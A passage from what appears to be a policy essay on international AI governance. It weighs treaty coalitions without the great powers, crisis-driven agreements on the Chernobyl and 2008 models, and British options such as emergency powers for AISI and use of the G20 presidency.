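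Treaties without the great powers have a mixed record. Canada led the negotiations for the 1997 Ottawa treaty against landmines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia never did. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have since left because they fear Russia. All three signed the September call on AI, but they might decide that obeying a ban was too risky if Russia or China were building dangerous AI outside it.

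A coalition would be most useful for preparation. Its members could register their own chips, practise inspecting one another's data centres and agree on what counts as a serious incident. They have few frontier laboratories between them, so inspections would reveal little that they want to keep secret.

### Agreement after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after AI causes a disaster. They point to the Chernobyl accident, which led to new rules on nuclear safety, and to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. In both cases experts had understood the danger beforehand, but governments acted only after the harm from doing nothing had become obvious.

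The model helps explain why this could work. A disaster would raise both governments' estimates of the risk at the same time, and each could see that the other was frightened too. Reports and speeches can make one government more cautious, but they rarely convince it that its rival has also become more cautious.

Governments agreed to fairly modest measures after Chernobyl, though. Within five months they had adopted conventions on early notification of accidents and on assistance after them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Governments did not transfer their nuclear power stations to an international authority. An AI disaster of similar size might lead to compulsory incident reports and some testing but still leave research with the companies.

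The events of 2026 point the same way. After the break-in at Hugging Face, there were calls for isolation and a watchdog, and the United States and China agreed to create their incident channel, but no government closed a laboratory. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that this was a warning, not a crisis, since nobody died. But a disaster could also make the race worse. If Washington blamed a Chinese model for an attack on the American power grid, it might decide it needed better AI quickly.

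They therefore recommend that governments prepare now by drafting treaties, agreeing in advance which risks are unacceptable, and giving AI institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis rather than only an advisory role. They also recommend developing ways to shut models down quickly and building channels between diplomats and between experts. Britain could do much of this alone. Parliament could give AISI emergency powers, and the Foreign Office could turn Scher and colleagues' draft into several smaller agreements for states to adopt separately.

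The G20 presidency would be far more useful in a crisis than in an ordinary year. Britain chaired the G20 in 2009 and hosted the London summit that created the Financial Stability Board, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The leaders could act that quickly partly because they were enlarging an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum. For AI, the closest equivalents are the network of national institutes and the UN's scientific panel, and neither has the power to inspect a laboratory.

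Waiting for a disaster to persuade the United States and China to join is risky, because it would have to be bad enough to change minds in both governments but small enough to leave them able to act. People who fear losing control of a superintelligent system have particular reason not to wait, since humanity might not recover from the first such failure.
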